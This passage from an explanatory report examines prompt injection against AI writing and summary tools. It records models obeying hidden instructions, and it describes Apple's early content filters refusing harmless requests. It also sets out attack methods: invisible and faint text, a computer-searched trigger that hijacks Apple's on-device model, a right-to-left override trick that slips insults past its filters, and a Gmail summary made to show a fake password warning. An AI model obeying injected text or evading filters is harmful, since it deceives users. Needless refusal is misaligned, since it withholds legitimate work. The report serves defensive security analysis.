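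Graves got much lower figures. He gave five models trivia questions with an invisible command to reply with a different answer, and graded 8,308 outputs. When the models couldn't run code and had no hint about the hidden text, they followed the command in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run code but still had no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%. It reached 98% to 100% only when the models could run code and the prompt included an explanation that hidden text was present, and then only for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. An attacker who controls only a document normally can't add that explanation to the system prompt.

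The type of command may account for part of the difference. A model can add a code to an essay and still do what the user asked, whereas Graves's command required it to give the wrong answer. An attacker's command to add one sentence to a summary is more like the command to add a code.

Neither study tested Apple's on-device model or Phi Silica, the small model behind Click to Do. A small model might be unable to read the characters. Llama 3 and Llama 4 Scout never followed the hidden instructions in tests by Aiersilan and colleagues, who attribute this to tokenizers that lose the tags before they reach the model.

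### Comments, metadata and alternative text

A web page also contains text that its author never meant to display. Programmers leave comments in the code. Meta tags hold information such as a short description for search engines, and alternative text describes images for screen reader users. Copying a passage normally leaves this text out, so it is mainly a problem for tools that read the page's code.

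Even those tools may not receive everything. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that raw page code is often too long for a model, since a single text box can take more than 100 lines. Developers can instead use the browser's *accessibility tree*, a shorter outline of the page made for screen readers. It leaves out programmers' comments but includes alternative text, which screen readers need.

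Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested whether hidden instructions change a model's summary of a web page when the model receives the page's full code. They built 141 pairs of pages, such as blogs, news articles and product listings. The pages in each pair were identical except that one contained an instruction, hidden by one of eight methods chosen at random. They gave the code and the extracted visible text to two models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, and asked for a one-paragraph summary. The hidden instruction changed the summary on about 29% of the pages with Llama and 16% with Gemma. In one case, an instruction in a meta tag made one of the models summarise a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate.

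| Hiding method | Successes on Llama 4 Scout | Successes on Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta tag | 17 | 6 |
| Comment in the code | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script | 2 | 0 |
| The other four methods, including alternative text | 0 | 0 |

These are counts rather than rates, because the random choice did not guarantee the same number of pages for each method. Transparent text did best on Gemma. Browsers treat it as displayed text, so the model may have received it twice, once in the code and once in the visible text. For the same reason, a tool that extracts only the text the browser treats as visible can still pick up words that no user can see.

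Apple's Writing Tools and Notepad's Rewrite and Summarize commands work on text the user selects, so comments and meta tags should rarely reach them. Transparent text could reach them if the user selects across it.

### Visible text that nobody reads

Attackers can leave instructions in plain visible text, which was the most common method in the web pages that Unit 42 detected, at 37.8%. HTML attributes, which are settings in the page's code, made up just under a fifth, and text hidden by the page's code made up 16.9%. One site that impersonated a betting company put its instruction in the footer, after the copyright notice, recommending the site as the only trusted source.

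Instructions written in ordinary visible text reach the model by every route, including a screenshot if that part of the page is on screen. They contain no odd characters or formatting for software to detect. They escape notice only because the user does not read that far, so a sentence on page 30 of a contract may be as well hidden as white text.

Unit 42's percentages cover only what its systems detected, and visible text may be easier to detect. They don't measure which methods worked. Detection also produces many false alarms. When Google scanned an archive of public web pages in 2026, most of the apparent injections came from research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's own article, for example, quotes malicious prompts and opens with a visible note telling AI agents not to follow them.

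### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens a chat assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in from the link's address. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using these buttons to hide a second request in the prompt, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. This could work on assistants with *memory*, a store of facts and preferences that they keep from one conversation to the next.

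Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All came from real businesses rather than criminals, and one of them sold security products. Free software for making the buttons helps explain why the practice had spread.

The count does not measure how many assistants stored the request. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. Users can find the prompt by hovering over the button and reading the address, but few people check this before clicking a summary button.

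These buttons target chat assistants with memory, not the rewriting features in operating systems. The user starts Writing Tools or Notepad's Summarize from a menu, so the website does not supply the request. The similar names could still confuse people, because a website's button looks like the same harmless command.

### What a screen image keeps and loses

A tool that reads text from a picture of the screen should not pick up invisible characters, because they don't appear in the picture. Click to Do appears to work this way, since Microsoft says it finds the text in its screenshot with optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters in an image. If the model receives only this text, tag characters cannot reach it, and neither can comments, metadata, text outside the window or letters that exactly match their background. This follows from Microsoft's description, not from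 a test of the feature.

Instructions can also be hidden in faint text. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, for the rival browser maker Brave (*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*). Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers wrote instructions in light blue on yellow, which people could hardly see, and Comet extracted the words and treated them as commands. They suspected that Comet used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text, but could not confirm this because its code is not public. They demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it worked.

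Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes web pages that shrink instructions to a single pixel. Copying the text would still pick up these instructions, but OCR can't read them from a screenshot because the image contains too little detail to form letters. OCR is more likely to pick up small print that a person could read with some effort.

Pictures can also carry instructions that copying text would miss. A photo of a poster contains no selectable text, but OCR can turn its words into source text. Trail of Bits, a security company, has shown that attackers can exploit *image scaling* in Google Assistant and several Gemini interfaces. These systems shrink a large picture before passing it to the model, and an attacker can design one in which readable words appear only after shrinking.

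Click to Do users have some protection that Comet users lacked, because they select a passage instead of submitting the whole screenshot. A faint instruction would have to be inside that passage, and OCR would have to recognise it. Microsoft's description doesn't rule out either condition being met.

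## The 2025 attack on Apple's on-device model and its content filters

Zhou's demonstration proved that source text can take over Rewrite, but it didn't measure how often an attack would succeed. In 2025, researchers at RSAC, which hosts the security conference of the same name, measured this for Apple's on-device model and made it print insults of their choosing in 76 of 100 attempts. Apple also uses this model for Writing Tools, but RSAC reached it through the interface for app developers, not the Writing Tools menu.

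### The filters around the model

Since 2025, Apple has let other companies' apps use its on-device model through the Foundation Models framework, a programming interface that takes a prompt and returns the model's reply. RSAC believes that apps have no other way to reach the model and cannot read its parameters.

RSAC assumed that every request goes through three stages inside a single call to the operating system. A content filter first checks the prompt. If it finds unsafe content, the call fails and the model never runs. Otherwise, the model writes a reply and a second filter checks it. If the reply is unsafe, the app gets an error instead of the text.

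Part of this account is inferred, because Apple has not published how its filters reach a decision or in what form they examine the text. In its 2025 developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, Apple confirmed that it applies "guardrails" to both the model's input and its output. It said the output check should block harmful text even when a prompt is worded to get past the input check. 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections* notes that the attack worked even though the researchers were not certain how the filtering was arranged.

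The model also has some resistance of its own, because Apple trained it to treat sensitive topics with caution. The security company CyCraft examined both protections in June 2025. According to CyCraft's *A First Look*, the filters usually stopped openly malicious prompts before the model could refuse them, so the effect of the training was hard to observe separately.

The filters look for harmful content, such as profanity. Neither Apple's nor RSAC's description suggests that they check who wrote an instruction. A stranger's email could tell the model to say that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and neither the instruction nor the resulting summary would contain harmful content. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), lists susceptibility to prompt injection among the risks that the company works to reduce, but a filter for harmful content would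 address only some injections.

Early versions also blocked a lot of harmless text. In the developer-forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, people building news and camping apps complained that the framework rejected mainstream political articles, any report of a death, and questions about where to put a tent. One developer found that a beta would not name the capital of France but answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. An Apple employee apologised and suggested using a permissive setting that turns the filters off when summarising news articles.

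An app that summarises web pages with that setting resembles the target RSAC had in mind, except that an attacker would have no filters to get past. It is unclear which setting Writing Tools uses. A permissive one would make sense because people need to proofread police reports and obituaries.

### The attacker's position

RSAC imagined an iPhone app that uses the model to automate a task involving emails, web pages or PDF documents. The attacker has written part of one of those documents and has no other access to the phone or the app. The attacker wants the app to display text that the filters would normally block, such as a phishing message.

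The attack is an indirect prompt injection. To succeed, it has to make the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the app's and get both the instruction and the reply past the filters. RSAC used a separate technique for each task.

### A trigger found by computer search

To take control of the model, RSAC used a method that one of its researchers, Dario Pasquini, had developed with two colleagues. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) divides an injection into a *payload*, the instruction that the attacker wants carried out, and a *trigger*, the wording around it that makes the model treat the payload as a command. "Ignore previous instructions" is a trigger written by hand. Pasquini and his colleagues used a computer to search for more effective ones. A typical result has 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it, and looks like scraps of code mixed with unrelated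 words.

The search needs a score to tell it whether one trigger is better than another. Let *a* be a payload and *r*(*a*) the reply the model gives when *a* is the whole prompt. Let *p* be an app's prompt, *g* some innocent text for the app to work on, and *t*(*a*) the payload wrapped in the trigger *t*. The search tries to find the *t* that maximises

E [ P( *r*(*a*) | *p* containing *g* with *t*(*a*) inserted ) ]

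where P is the probability that the model assigns to a reply and E is the average over many payloads, prompts and innocent texts. A trigger scores well if the model, after reading the app's entire prompt, would probably answer as though it had read only the payload. With a perfect trigger, the app's own task would have no effect on the output.

The program usually starts with random tokens. In each round, it draws a batch of prompts and payloads and uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which token changes would raise the score. It tries some of these changes and keeps the best trigger for the next round. The search usually takes 150 to 250 rounds.

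Because the score is an average over many cases, an attacker can put a new instruction inside a finished trigger without repeating the search. Pasquini and colleagues drew payloads from a set of about 50,000 instructions and assembled prompts from parts that allow roughly a million combinations. The tasks in those prompts included summarising a text, translating it and rewriting it in a more formal tone, so the search covered some of the jobs that writing tools do.

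The trigger also still works when other text surrounds it. During the search, the program inserted the payload at a random point in a different harmless passage each time. The researchers also banned line breaks, because many apps split long documents into chunks at line breaks and give the model only the chunks that seem relevant to the user's question. In a simulation with 500-character chunks, about 80% of the payloads reached the model whole.

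Pasquini and colleagues tested triggers on four open models with 100 prompts and payloads that the search had not used. The attack success rate averaged 91%, and on every model the trigger did at least twice as well as the best of 12 handwritten ones. These figures include partial successes, in which the model carried out both the payload and its original task. In one example, a model asked to document code first listed famous paintings, as the payload requested, and then documented the code.

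The search also produced forged turn markers, even though the researchers had excluded the exact markers from it. Triggers for the two Mistral models contained near copies of the marker that opens an instruction. Zhan and colleagues later measured how well such near copies work.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried the method on HuggingChat, a working chatbot service. They hid a payload in invisible text on Pasquini's web page and asked the chatbot who Pasquini was. The payload was an instruction to convince the user that Pasquini did not exist and to recommend looking for Spider-Man instead. The attack worked on the default model and the other chat models the site offered.

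To calculate which tokens to change, the attacker needs a copy of the model whose internal workings are readable. Triggers made for one model often fail on another. The one made for OpenChat3.5 did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other models. Triggers work fairly well on modified versions of the model they were made for. Starting the search from a handwritten trigger produces one that works on more models but is slightly less effective.

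It is unclear how RSAC met this requirement. Its posts describe the model's parameters as inaccessible to users and apps, and do not explain where the trigger for Apple's model came from. If RSAC took it from an open model, or found it using only the model's outputs, anyone with a recent Mac might be able to repeat the work, but far fewer people could if RSAC needed special access to the model.

### How the forbidden words got past the filters

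If RSAC had used the trigger alone, an insult or a phishing message would still have had to pass the filters. RSAC got around them with the *right-to-left override*, a Unicode control character used to mix languages such as Arabic and English. Software displays the letters after this character from right to left but stores them in their original order.

Suppose "drawer" were a forbidden word. An attacker could ask the model to output the override character followed by "reward". The user would read "drawer", even though the stored text doesn't contain that word.

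| Stage | What it receives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A document that includes the word stored backwards | It finds no forbidden word, so the model runs |
| Model | The same document, with a trigger around the attacker's instruction | It outputs the override character and the backwards word |
| Output filter | The backwards word | It finds no forbidden word, so the app gets the reply |
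| Screen | The same characters, with the override character | The user reads the word in its normal order |

Both filters failed because they apparently checked the characters in stored order. An output filter adds little protection if it misses the same things as the input filter. Pasquini expressed surprise that the trick "just worked", since attackers have used it against other security filters for years. RSAC says the trick also got past the model's own training with high probability.

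The trick fails if the app removes the override character before displaying the reply, because the user then sees only backwards text. The trick also produces visible text, unlike the invisible tag characters that FireTail tested, and in RSAC's test that text was an obvious insult.

An attacker who wants the model to produce a plausible falsehood doesn't need this trick. RSAC makes a similar point with a joke about an attacker who only wants to promote healthier eating, a message the filters would have no reason to block. The trigger is the more worrying half of the attack for writing tools, because a changed date or a false recommendation can mislead a reader without using any forbidden word.

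### What the 76% measures

RSAC's researchers prepared three pools of text. The first contained tasks for the model, such as editing a text to follow American spelling and punctuation. The second contained offensive or harmful strings they had written, and the third contained paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles. For each trial, they drew one item at random from each pool, wrapped the harmful string in the trigger and the display trick, and inserted it into the Wikipedia paragraph. They then sent the whole prompt to Apple's model through the operating system.

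The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials. With so few trials, the rate over all possible combinations from these pools could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, gives

(0.7792 ± 0.0859) ÷ 1.0384

or about 67% to 83%. This covers only chance in the random draws. RSAC chose the tasks and wrote the harmful strings, and other choices could have produced a rate outside the interval. The harmful strings may also have been easy or hard for the model to reproduce backwards, which has little to do with whether it obeyed.

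RSAC did not publish separate results for the trigger and the display trick. Since a trial counted as a success only if both worked, each must have worked in at least 76 of the 100 trials. The other 24 could have failed because a filter blocked the text, or because the model refused, did its original task, or garbled the backwards phrase. RSAC also did not report a comparison with a plain handwritten instruction, so the test does not show how much the computer search helped against Apple's model.

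The 76% figure also does not measure how often the attack would succeed in Writing Tools. Apple said in its talk that Writing Tools uses the same language model, and the spelling task is close to what Proofread does. But Writing Tools adds its own instructions, and possibly the task-specific adapters that Willison expected to find, either of which could make the model more or less likely to follow injected text. RSAC's result and Zhou's demonstration on the Rewrite button make it likely that a trigger of this kind could have worked in Writing Tools in 2025, but they do not establish how often.

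RSAC says the possible damage depends on what data and functions an app gives the model. In The Register's *Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing at users* (2026), RSAC's head of research, Petros Efstathopoulos, said the team had verified that the attack could add an entry to the user's contacts, which might put a stranger's number under a name the user trusts. Writing Tools only returns text, so this example applies to apps that let the model take actions.

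### The estimate of exposed users

RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* estimates that 100,000 to 1 million people were using apps vulnerable to the attack when the researchers discovered it. According to a footnote, RSAC counted the App Store reviews of apps that Apple had highlighted by September 2025 for using the on-device model. It estimated total downloads by assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review, then estimated how many of those downloads were recent enough to include the version with the model.

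At 5%, each review stands for 20 downloads, and at 0.5% it stands for 200. That assumption alone would account for the tenfold range in the result. RSAC calls the calculation rough, and in one place puts the upper end at "more than 1 million". The Register mistakenly reported the figure as up to a million *apps*.

The estimate could be too low because it leaves out apps that Apple did not highlight. It could also be too high, because an attack requires a stranger to get text into the vulnerable app. RSAC names SmartGym, a fitness app, as one that might expose health data, but it did not demonstrate an attack on it, and people don't normally load strangers' documents into a fitness app. An app that summarises email would be much easier to reach.

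RSAC estimated that at least 200 million devices able to run Apple Intelligence were in use in December 2025. Because this estimate counts capable devices, it is a better guide to how many people could use Writing Tools than to how many were exposed to the attack.

### The fix and the iOS 27 models

RSAC reported the attack to Apple on October 15, 2025. Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on March 24, 2026, and reviewed RSAC's technical post before it appeared in April. RSAC had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real users.

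Efstathopoulos told The Register that the update stops the attack, but RSAC has not published figures from a repeat of the 100 trials. Apple did not answer The Register's questions about the fix. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* says Apple also changed its cloud servers, a change that RSAC's posts do not mention.

How much protection Apple's fix provides depends on what Apple changed. Filters that handle the override character properly would stop the display trick, but the trigger would still work for any payload without forbidden words. Blocking the trigger RSAC used would also do little, because an attacker could run the search again to find another. Pasquini and colleagues ran the same search twice on one model from different random starting points and got two equally effective triggers that shared only 5% of their tokens. Training the model to resist such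 triggers in general would be a more lasting improvement, but only a test with newly searched triggers could show whether Apple has done this.

The model and the filters have changed since then. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests which used to work began to trigger the filters around the release of iOS 26.5. In another thread, *Foundation Models*, a developer described a health app that summarised users' glucose readings without trouble on iOS 26. On the second beta of iOS 27, all its prompts failed, even with the permissive setting, because the model refused to answer prompts that the filter had let through.

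There appears to be no published prompt injection test of the iOS 27 models. The developers' complaints suggest that the model became more cautious about medical subjects, but a model can refuse to discuss glucose and still follow a stranger's instruction to change a delivery address. RSAC's 76% rate applies to a system that Apple has since replaced, and the rate for the current one is unknown.

### Whether smaller models are easier to steer

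Apple's on-device model had about 3 billion parameters in 2025, while the large models on company servers have hundreds of billions. The Register says the model's small size makes it easier to attack than a cloud model, and heise online reports a general belief that weaker models are easier targets. RSAC did not run its attack on a larger model, so its results don't show whether the model's size made the attack easier.

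Some tests support the belief. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) took injections from real web pages and tried them on models of different sizes. The small models followed 4.2% of them, the large ones 1.2%, and the medium and closed commercial ones 0.6%. The format of the page made more difference than model size. Models given plain text without the page's code were more likely to mistake the injection for part of the page, especially the weaker models. A writing tool that sends a small model only the words of a selection would create the same conditions. The low rates on other formats don't necessarily show resistance to injection, because in many of those cases the model produced no usable output.

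Other comparisons show no steady trend with model size. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested 480 prompts on several sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of open models. Among the sizes that could do the normal task reliably, the attack success rate rose to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, did the normal task about as well but followed only 27.1% of the attacks, so the choice of model family can matter much more than a change in size.

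In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), larger models were mostly more vulnerable to injected text meant to change how they ranked search results, but the smallest model was sometimes an exception. One variant of the attack succeeded 75% of the time against the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only 3% of the time against the version with 1.7 billion.

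Training could explain much of this variation. Ganiuly (2025), in *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat*, found GPT-4 the most resistant of a small group of older models and concluded that safety training mattered more than size alone. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters never obeyed a direct order to ignore their instructions, but always obeyed when the attacker instead used line breaks or imitated a prompt template. The researchers suspect, as Ye and colleagues did, that training had taught the models to recognise the familiar wording of the direct order.

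A small model might resist prompt injection better if its maker trains it for a single job. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) compared such models with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general-purpose model on which both types of attack worked every time. On average, attacks on the specialised models succeeded roughly between a tenth and a quarter as often. The models that did their normal task best were also the easiest to attack, perhaps because a model that follows instructions well also follows an attacker's instructions. If Apple uses adapters for Rewrite or Summary, they could make Writing Tools harder to hijack than the general model that RSAC tested.

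Large models are also vulnerable to injection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents built on many models, and attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs, as judged by another language model. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a necessary part of the task and carried them out alongside the user's request. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user would often have seen nothing wrong.

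None of these studies tested Apple's model, and their results are too mixed to predict its behaviour from its size. Where the model runs may matter more than its size, because an attacker who owns a Mac can try thousands of triggers on the same model that the victim has. A company running a cloud model could notice the failed attempts and block the account, but attempts on the attacker's own computer don't have to reach Apple.

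## What a manipulated summary or rewrite does to its reader

A tool that can only return text can still do harm, because people act on what they read and are responsible for what they send. Suppose a tenant uses one for correspondence with a landlord. A summary might add a false statement, such as a new bank account for the rent, or omit the deadline for objecting to a rent increase. If the tenant asks for a politer version of a reply refusing the increase, the rewrite might accept the increase instead. If a stranger posing as the landlord sends a clumsy demand for money, the phone might summarize it in one line at the top of the inbox, without the clumsy wording that could have warned the tenant.

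An injected instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model could cause any of these. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that adds a false statement, but most of the evidence below on omissions and changed meaning comes from tools that nobody was attacking.

### The false security warning in Gmail

In *Phishing For Gemini*, Figueroa (2025) described an attack on the email summaries that Google's Gemini writes in Gmail. An outside researcher had submitted the flaw to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products, which Figueroa manages. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) identifies the researcher as blurrylogic.

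The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that also contains an instruction in invisible text. When the recipient opens it and chooses "Summarize this email", Gemini follows the instruction and ends its summary with a warning that the recipient's Gmail password has been compromised, along with a phone number to call. Anyone who called the number would reach the attacker, who could then ask for the password. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect.

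If the same warning had appeared in the visible email, the recipient could have checked the sender's address and wondered why a stranger was writing about their password. In the summary, the warning appears in Google's own interface and concerns a Google account, so the recipient can reasonably think it comes from Google.

Figueroa rated the risk as moderate because an attacker can send the email in bulk but each victim still has to ask for a summary. Some victims may not have to ask, however. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that when its journalist repeated the test, the flaw also affected the summaries Gmail produces automatically for long threads. The journalist also got Gemini to include links to phishing sites.

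In *Google AI email summaries can be hacked to hide phishing attacks*, a Google spokesperson told Knutsson (2025) that defending against prompt injection was "a continued priority". The spokesperson said Google had already deployed strong defences, was adding more, and had not seen anyone use this technique in a real attack. According to Android Authority, Google also trains its models to resist malicious instructions and removes suspicious links from summaries.

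Removing links would not have stopped the original demonstration, which used a phone number. Figueroa advised security teams to scan summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language as well. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and this one worked despite the protections Google introduced afterwards. Figueroa did not give a success rate, so the case shows that the attack was possible in July 2025 but not how reliable it was.

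### Scam messages marked as priority

A scammer can get similar help from a summary without injecting anything. Apple Intelligence summarises emails and notifications and also marks some of them as priorities. Apple says priority messages in Mail are time-sensitive, such as an invitation with a deadline that day. Scams often set deadlines too, because a victim in a hurry is less likely to check. A feature that looks for urgency will pick out some scams unless it also takes the sender into account.

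During the iOS 18.1 beta in 2024, several people on Reddit said that Apple's Mail app was marking phishing emails as priority, and Android Authority suggested that the software was judging emails by their text alone. In January 2025, Crikey's *Apple’s new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025) reported that the released version was rephrasing scam messages in ways that made them look more legitimate, then flagging them as priority. One of these emails claimed that an iPhone user owed $465, according to ProPakistani's *Apple Intelligence is Making Scam Messages Appear Legitmate on iPhones* (2025). The next month, in a thread on Apple's forum called *Apple “Intelligence” is promoting phishing attempts in Priority in Apple Mail*, someone complained that three of the four emails in their priority section were phishing attempts they could not remove.

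The summary probably misleads readers by replacing the scammer's wording, including any bad spelling or odd phrasing that might have put them off. The label probably does so by suggesting that Apple has looked at the message and found it important.

These are individual complaints, so they don't show what share of scam messages get the label or whether anyone lost money because of it. An attacker could also inject an instruction to describe an email as urgent, but the scammers in these reports apparently got the label without one.

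### The BBC headline and other ordinary errors

In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, an iPhone showed a summary of three BBC News notifications. The first item was that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had not reported it. The other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which probably made the false one easier to believe.

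The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment. The BBC also reported on a screenshot that appeared to show an earlier summary of New York Times notifications, with the words "Netanyahu arrested". The story was about the International Criminal Court issuing a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not verify the screenshot, but if it is genuine, omitting the warrant made the summary false.

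No attacker was involved in either case. Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from Apple's small on-device model, and thought it irresponsible to let a model summarise headlines without human review.

Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 and brought them back that July, in the fourth beta of iOS 26. Users could now choose which categories of app to summarise, and Apple said it had improved the summaries, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Users who turned them on for news saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* also mentions an option to report a bad summary. A warning at set-up doesn't make the summaries more accurate, and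 users who have to verify each one save little time. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described further strange summaries after the feature returned.

Summaries of private email also contain errors, and no newspaper will complain about those. One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025) shows one summary that changed the price of a used book from $4.27 to $427, and another that listed three bike rides when the receipt was for two.

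AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) measured some errors of this kind in Apple's on-device model. When the model summarised 900 ambiguous social situations, it made up a connection 15% of the time. A Google model about a third of the size did so 6% of the time. The researchers also had Apple's model summarise 200 invented news stories. It mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was White and in more than 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian.

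The 15% comes from situations the researchers chose because they invited a wrong guess, so it is not an error rate for everyday notifications. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains that the researchers also used the model through Apple's developer framework. The notification feature may use different instructions.

Apple has since released new on-device models with iOS 27. Lane (2026) calls them "a real step up" but gives no measurements in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, a post published on a software vendor's blog before the public release. There appears to be no published error rate for the current summaries.

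### Why a user cannot tell an error from an attack

If a summary of a supplier's invoice gives the wrong amount, the user can't tell from the summary whether the model misread the price, as it apparently did with the used book, or the supplier hid an instruction in the invoice to state that figure.

A reader who opens the invoice can see that the figure is wrong but not why, because the instruction would be invisible. A second summary doesn't settle the question, because models often produce different text from the same input, so a mistake may recur and an injection may fail the second time. To find the cause, someone would have to examine the exact text the model received, which writing tools don't normally display. Figueroa suggested that AI companies let users trace why a line appeared in a summary.

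Ordinary errors can make attacks harder to recognize. A user who has seen a few absurd summaries will probably blame the next wrong figure on the software too, and if they report it, the maker receives another complaint about quality. But an attack is likely to do more harm than a random mistake because the attacker can choose a plausible figure, while most people would notice a random error such as a $427 charge for a used book.

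### Changed meaning in text sent under the user's name

When a rewritten message misleads someone, it is often the recipient, who will hold the user responsible for the words. Models change the meaning of what they edit even without an attacker.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments on each. Even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, the models significantly altered the meaning. One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and that perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the first claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps" from the second. The expert's comments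 may have encouraged some of the changes, so a proofreading command that receives only the text might make fewer.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect readers. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced another version. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and their opinions 4.5 points more extreme. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme.

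The effect was smaller when the model started from the writer's finished paragraph, the condition closest to what Rewrite does. Ratings moved by an average of 4.8 points when the request was to "rewrite" the paragraph and 6.0 when it was to "improve" it, compared with 10.5 when the model had only a number showing how far the writer agreed with the proposal.

These changes were side effects, but an attacker could aim for a particular change, for example by hiding an instruction in an email thread so that the user's reply accepts a price the user meant to refuse. This works only if the model follows the instruction and the user sends the reply without noticing the change.

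### How often people catch a changed meaning

Röttger and colleagues asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it in only 23% of cases, usually very slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%. In a second study of 669 new writers, pop-up messages warned some of them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred the AI version. The researchers concluded that human review was "at best a weak safeguard".

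Writers who leave an AI-written paragraph unedited may still have noticed what changed. When writers preferred the AI version, they said just over half of the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own. These writers also had less at stake than someone answering a landlord. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email on phones, participants composed 30% of the emails entirely from AI suggestions without editing them afterwards, yet they generally felt in control of the content.

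*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when text is replaced. Fifty participants read pairs of AI-written answers, chose the better one and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many people would probably notice changes to an email they had written themselves more often, since these participants had only just read both answers. But as with silent replacement, participants could not see the original next to the new text.

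Whether a user notices a manipulated rewrite depends partly on how the tool displays its changes. If it replaces the text silently, the user has to remember the original or, in Apple's Writing Tools, press a button to compare. A preview such as Notepad's lets the user reject the new version, but the user still has to find the differences. Apple's Proofread underlines its changes, so the user can see where they are.

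*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor called InkSync that marks each suggested edit in the document for the writer to accept or dismiss. In the paper's survey of 64 professionals, 17% said they copied a chatbot's new version of a document in full. InkSync also warns the writer when an edit adds new information and suggests web searches to check it. In a test on sales emails, writers accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits with this checking procedure. A separate review of the finished documents could find up to 73% of the inaccurate edits.

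InkSync would give only partial protection against an attack. Ordinary software compares the old and new wording, so an injected instruction could not easily hide a changed word from the user. But the warning about new information depends on the model labeling the edits that add it, and an injected instruction might make the model omit the label. The warning also covers only additions, so an edit that deletes a deadline would not trigger it.

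Marks are most useful when there are few of them. A change of tone can affect every sentence, which makes one important change easy to miss among dozens of harmless ones. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) found a similar problem in AI models that check whether an edit preserves meaning. Kaliutau made one small change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and had a model reword everything around it. Four models then judged whether each altered passage kept the original meaning. The study did not test human readers, but its results matter for any maker that plans to use a second model as a checker. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved the altered passage.

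| Checking model | Only the small change | Same change, with the rest reworded | Same reworded passage, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

With the checklist, the model had to check each factual claim, negation, frequency and expression of certainty. Without it, DeepSeek once described the shift from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage anyway. The rewording often introduced other possible changes of meaning, which were further reasons to reject these passages. For edits where the exact claim matters, Kaliutau recommends showing the original words next to the new ones.

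Marking changes can't help much with a summary, because most of its wording is new. To check the summary, the user would have to compare it with the source text, and people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the source.

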